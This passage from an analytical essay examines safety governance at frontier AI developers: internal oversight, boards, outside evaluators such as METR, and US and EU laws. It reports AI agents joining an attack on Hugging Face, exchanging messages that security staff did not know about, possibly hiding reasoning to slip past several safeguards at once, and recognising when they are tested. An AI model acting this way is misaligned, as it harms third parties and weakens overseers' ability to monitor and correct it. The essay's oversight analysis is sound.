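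AI developers can't do this calculation, because a model has no separate parts with known failure rates. They can stack safeguards around it, as OpenAI describes, but the benefit depends on the safeguards failing independently. Three independent safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1%. If the same attacks got past all three, they would together miss 10%. A model that can hide its reasoning might defeat several safeguards at once.

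Data on accidents is scarce too. Ellul and Yerramilli could compare dozens of banks over more than a decade that included a severe crisis. Nobody can run the same study on the companies building the most advanced AI, because there are only a handful and none has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale their safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

AI systems also change much faster than aircraft. The first 737 flew in 1967, and Boeing was still certifying new versions half a century later. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, so a certificate for one model would soon be out of date. It makes more sense to check how the company tests and monitors all its models.

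Outside experts are also harder to find in AI. The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers even though universities and rival manufacturers had been training people in the same subject for decades. Much of the relevant knowledge about advanced AI exists only inside a few companies, so a second-line oversight team at one of them would probably consist of former colleagues of the people it checks.

As Robinson's complaint implies, hiring people from aviation or nuclear power would help with this. They know how to investigate near misses, write escalation rules and decide in advance when to stop. They would need to work with AI researchers to recognise that a model was cheating. But NASA and Boeing had plenty of experience and still had serious safety failures, so experience is not enough.

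### What an AI developer could copy

The protections that transfer best to AI companies are useful whether the chance of a disaster is one in a hundred or one in a million, so nobody has to calculate it. Examples are a safety budget that launch managers can't cut and a rule that someone without a launch to deliver must approve every safety waiver. At OpenAI, such a person could decide whether to relax a safeguard because a rival had released a model with weaker safeguards.

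Job protections for safety leaders would also transfer well to AI companies. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, recommends that a bank get its board's approval before removing its chief risk officer, generally announce the removal publicly, and discuss the reasons with its regulator. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to explain to its board why it changed its head of Preparedness so often, though it may have had good reasons.

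NASA's practice of recording objections would require few resources. A developer could publish whether its safety staff had agreed with a launch, while keeping secret any details that would help attackers or rivals. Staff who expect publication might soften their advice, or managers might press them to agree. The practice would therefore work better combined with a separate budget and protection from dismissal, which would make both problems less likely.

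Pay is more awkward, because safety staff own the same shares as everyone else. A developer could pay cash to the people who judge its models and let them sell the shares they already have. Anthropic's employees expected an average of roughly $40 million each from the company's listing, so at that average, replacing 50 people's shares with cash would cost $2 billion. Anthropic has the cash to do this, although some of the 50 might prefer to keep their shares.

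## Boards, outside evaluators and laws

An AI company can take away its safety team's protected budget a year after granting it, but outsiders are harder to remove. Directors and trustees can overrule executives, evaluators can contradict a company in public, and governments can fine it. How much each achieves depends on what they can see, what they can make the company do, who pays them, and whether the company can end the arrangement.

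### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed its board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), within two weeks of the resignations of its Superalignment leaders. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its four members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it had to examine. OpenAI added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI safety, to the committee that summer. In September 2024 Altman left, Kolter became chair, and the committee gained the power to delay a release.

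The power of OpenAI's safety committee grew again in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured itself as a company controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan for a year and obtained commitments in return for not opposing it. The committee belongs to the Foundation and can require extra safeguards, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. That goes well beyond the right of review in the Preparedness Framework. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

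The committee doesn't seem to have publicly used this power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but declined to say whether it ever had. TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that the committee had the final say on releases such as Astra, and that OpenAI had not answered a question about Kolter's view of the recent incidents. No public evidence connects the committee to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

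The committee's silence could mean that executives fix problems before it has to step in, or that it approves whatever they propose. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which by publishing how often the committee has asked for changes, which would reveal no secrets.

The committee's members are part-time and learn about models mainly from the staff who brief them. In early July 2026, OpenAI's security leaders didn't know that its agents were exchanging messages, so they couldn't have told the committee about it. The Foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so the money for its charitable work depends on the company doing well.

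### A director who thinks some research should stop

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining that board as well as the Foundation's.

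In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He also asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is a sensible standard for a committee that works in private.

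By November, an OpenAI board member's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He thought companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security was too weak to prevent theft. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that fixing the problem would take months, possibly a year. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people shared his view.

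OpenAI has not announced any such stop. Christiano is one member of the committee, and its published power is to halt releases, whereas he objects to research done long before a release. The committee might be able to treat a pause in research as a required safeguard, but nobody has tested this publicly. His appointment clearly hasn't made him quieter, but it is much harder to tell whether it has given him influence over what OpenAI trains.

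### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust works more slowly. Under the design the company published in 2023, trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic elect some of its directors, eventually a majority. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They have included Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who joined in January 2026. The trust's best-known decisions are board appointments, such as that of Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025.

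The trustees' power to choose directors is a good remedy when a company drifts from its purpose over several years, but it is nearly useless against a bad launch planned for next week. They have to rely on directors to act, except on the few risk decisions that need the trust's approval. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its rules required it to consult the trustees first, but their advice is not public.

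Anthropic's 2023 design for the trust let a large enough majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a precaution for an experimental arrangement. The founders hold a majority of the vote on most matters, so other shareholders, including impatient investors, probably couldn't weaken the trust without their support. The trust has much less protection from the founders themselves.

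### Six days inside OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research examine what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually open about the terms of this access in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

OpenAI planned a two-day visit for the evaluators and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site. It also set the period they would cover, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the messages agents had exchanged during training since May and the agents' later activity on OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents: which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed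 to the bad behaviour.

The investigators could explain in great detail why an agent joined the attack. But the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs, so it wasn't their job to find out why staff had let a test continue in June.

OpenAI did not pay the outside evaluators and could redact any non-public information. The evaluators were free to describe the general terms and to say whether a redaction mattered. One redaction they marked concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the evaluators made corrections and changed its structure, emphasis and tone.

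If the investigators had left after two days, they would have had to rely on about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of an intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then took 100 messages at random, looked in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

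According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already said that a thorough investigation would take weeks or months and require the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either, and their remit didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour.

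The investigators also had too much to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. Wijk and colleagues warn that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, which may have made its summaries too charitable. They saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but weren't confident they would have noticed. A rival company's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send its transcripts to a competitor.

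The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. Three people worked for six days, so this came to roughly $22,000 per person per day. A university or a small regulator would struggle to pay for this, so the free credits were another way the investigation depended on the company.

Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the whole exercise took place at OpenAI's discretion and on its timetable. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, Carson (2026) wants the law to guarantee auditors continuing access and to make companies keep their logs. He is right that OpenAI set the terms, but it could have refused to let anyone in, leaving the public with only the company's own account.

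### METR's verdict on Anthropic

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 raised the company's estimate of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that estimate by arguing that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm in secret, that they are unlikely to have severe hidden faults in their behaviour, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the damage from any such faults.

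METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the first argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

The verdict depends on what current models can't do, so it will stop holding as models improve. Anthropic will then need the arguments about alignment and safeguards, which METR found weak. For the company's safety staff, the review is therefore mainly a warning about the next few models.

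METR had reached a similar verdict on a different part of the previous report, about AI that automates research. METR (2026) wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the company's evidence alone. It concluded that the risk was very low because of later tests and the lack of any public sign that the model could automate a whole field. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its staff survey, where one answer was about 6% of the sample.

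### What the public version left out

The internal version of the August report contained examples, missing from the public version, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version discusses the limits of monitoring, but according to ai.rud.is, the specific weaknesses appear only in the internal version. Anthropic has a good reason to keep them private, since a list of gaps would help an intruder, or a model that had learned about them, avoid detection. Still, a careful reader of the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

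Something similar happened with the estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company said publicly that the increase was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

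In both cases the private version was less reassuring than the public one. Two cases don't prove that Anthropic hides bad news on purpose, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits it with publishing things it could have kept quiet. The August report disclosed, for example, that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring, and that a gap in one of the company's classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

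Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it, and did neither, although the review was critical. But if a company vetoes a review, outsiders may never learn that it existed, so they can't tell from the published reviews how a company would treat a seriously damaging one.

### Evaluators with company laptops

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees much the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have desks and equipment at the company. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*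 (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the new terms on publication.

| | Investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | Review of Anthropic's report, published October 2026 | METR team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators see | About 1,300 transcripts, agents' messages, interviews | The internal report | Internal tools and staff |
| Who sets the questions | Agreed in advance; OpenAI sets the dates | Limited to one part of the report | METR publishes its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices |
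| Company's control over publication | Can redact anything non-public | Can redact or veto | No veto; redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model designs |
| Power to make the company change | None | None | None |

METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This is an improvement, but it has not yet been fully put into practice. When METR published its heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed on 5 November, Anthropic could still remove any non-public information, perhaps because the work had started under older terms.

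The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that the new arrangement is no check at all, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which might require an accountant to give up an audit. METR also says it works in a shared building that hosts some of those employees.

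Gyges is right that Anthropic's embedded evaluators lack the authority of the government examiners who work inside large banks, to whom Anthropic compares them. A bank can't remove its examiners. The complaint that the evaluators are too close to Anthropic is also fair, but few people understand these models and most of them know each other, so a strict rule on independence would exclude much of the available expertise. METR's reviews have also been blunter than one would expect from a captured evaluator, even when Anthropic held a veto.

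METR could still become more cautious without anyone asking it to or threatening to cut off its access. Its staff know that much of their work's value depends on that access, since METR can't get the same information elsewhere.

### Who pays the evaluator

METR takes no payment from companies for these assessments, but Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates the company. Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better, Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

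Good evidence for that comes from a very different industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

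The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment. It is also much easier to repeat a measurement of smoke than a test of a model that may recognise it is being tested. But two of the changes would work for AI without any new science. Companies could pay into a common fund, and somebody else could assign evaluators to them.

### What the laws require

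A company can choose whether to renew an evaluator's access, but it must comply with the law. The table shows what four sets of rules require of large developers.

| Rules | In force | Responsibilities | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, including how the company governs it; report critical incidents within 15 days | Not required, but the company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
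| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to California's | Every year from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; the EU could enforce the underlying law from August 2026 | Give named people responsibility for managing, monitoring and checking severe risks | Independent evaluation of a model, with exceptions |

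The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This gives safety staff a reader outside the company for work that customers never see. Developers must report incidents too, but most of the reportable categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report something like it would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived the company in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

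None of the three state laws sets a minimum budget, headcount or amount of computing power for safety. The European code comes closest, because its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise to give the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. "Enough" is vague, but a researcher whose requests for chips are repeatedly refused could at least point to a written duty.

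The code also calls for a structure similar to the three lines used in banking. One senior executive should support and monitor risk management, and should not also run research or product development. At OpenAI, Mia Glaese runs both research and safety, so the company would need to give this role to somebody else, and may have done so. If it hasn't, the July merger is hard to reconcile with the code, which the company signed.

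The code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate of sales. The maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at the same rate, so American fines of this size work mainly by embarrassing companies.

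Congress might go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties without being instructed to, and allow limits on how fast models' abilities grow. Most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Anthropic's leaked proposal would have given the government much weaker powers to block a model.

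### Help for safety staff, or more paperwork

The best evidence that outsiders improve internal work comes from the one hacking incident that Anthropic's first search missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found it in a set of overlooked transcripts while collecting material to share with METR. They then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This review found nothing else as serious. Staff rechecked their work because METR was about to look at it, before METR had made any criticism.

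An outside review can also help staff win arguments. An Anthropic employee who wants better monitoring can now quote METR, and an employee at a company that has signed the European code can quote the code's promise of resources. A review helps in this way only if the reviewer has seen enough to be specific. Managers will find a list of missed cases easier to act on, and harder to ignore, than general advice to improve monitoring.

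Outside scrutiny may also distort a safety team's work. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that organisations under audit often change their work to make it easy to check, and produce evidence of good procedures in place of good results. A safety team could easily do the same, with its best writers spending the spring on a risk report while nobody builds the harder test that the report needs. Anthropic's August report did not satisfy METR, despite its length.

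Paperwork also takes time away from safety research. If 20 safety researchers each spend a quarter of their time on reports for four authorities, the company loses the work of five full-time researchers. It can hire more people to write, but only the researchers know what the tests found. New York, Illinois and California ask for similar frameworks, so one document could probably serve all three, and a company with billions in revenue can afford the remaining paperwork. These laws don't cover small developers, for whom the burden would be a much stronger objection.

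Secrecy is the harder problem. An evaluator who sees everything but publishes little can still be useful to a board or a regulator, but the public has to trust the evaluator. It then matters more who pays the evaluator and whether the company can end the arrangement. Sending the full report to a government office with the staff to understand it would make the public less dependent on the evaluator, although governments can also leak information.

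Outside checks also depend on employees being willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact, five weeks after the results of the Hugging Face investigation came out. The two sides dispute the reasons. Anthropic now encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with alignment colleagues. If other companies gave the same permission in writing and specified exactly what it covered, employees could answer an evaluator's questions without wondering whether they might be fired for it.
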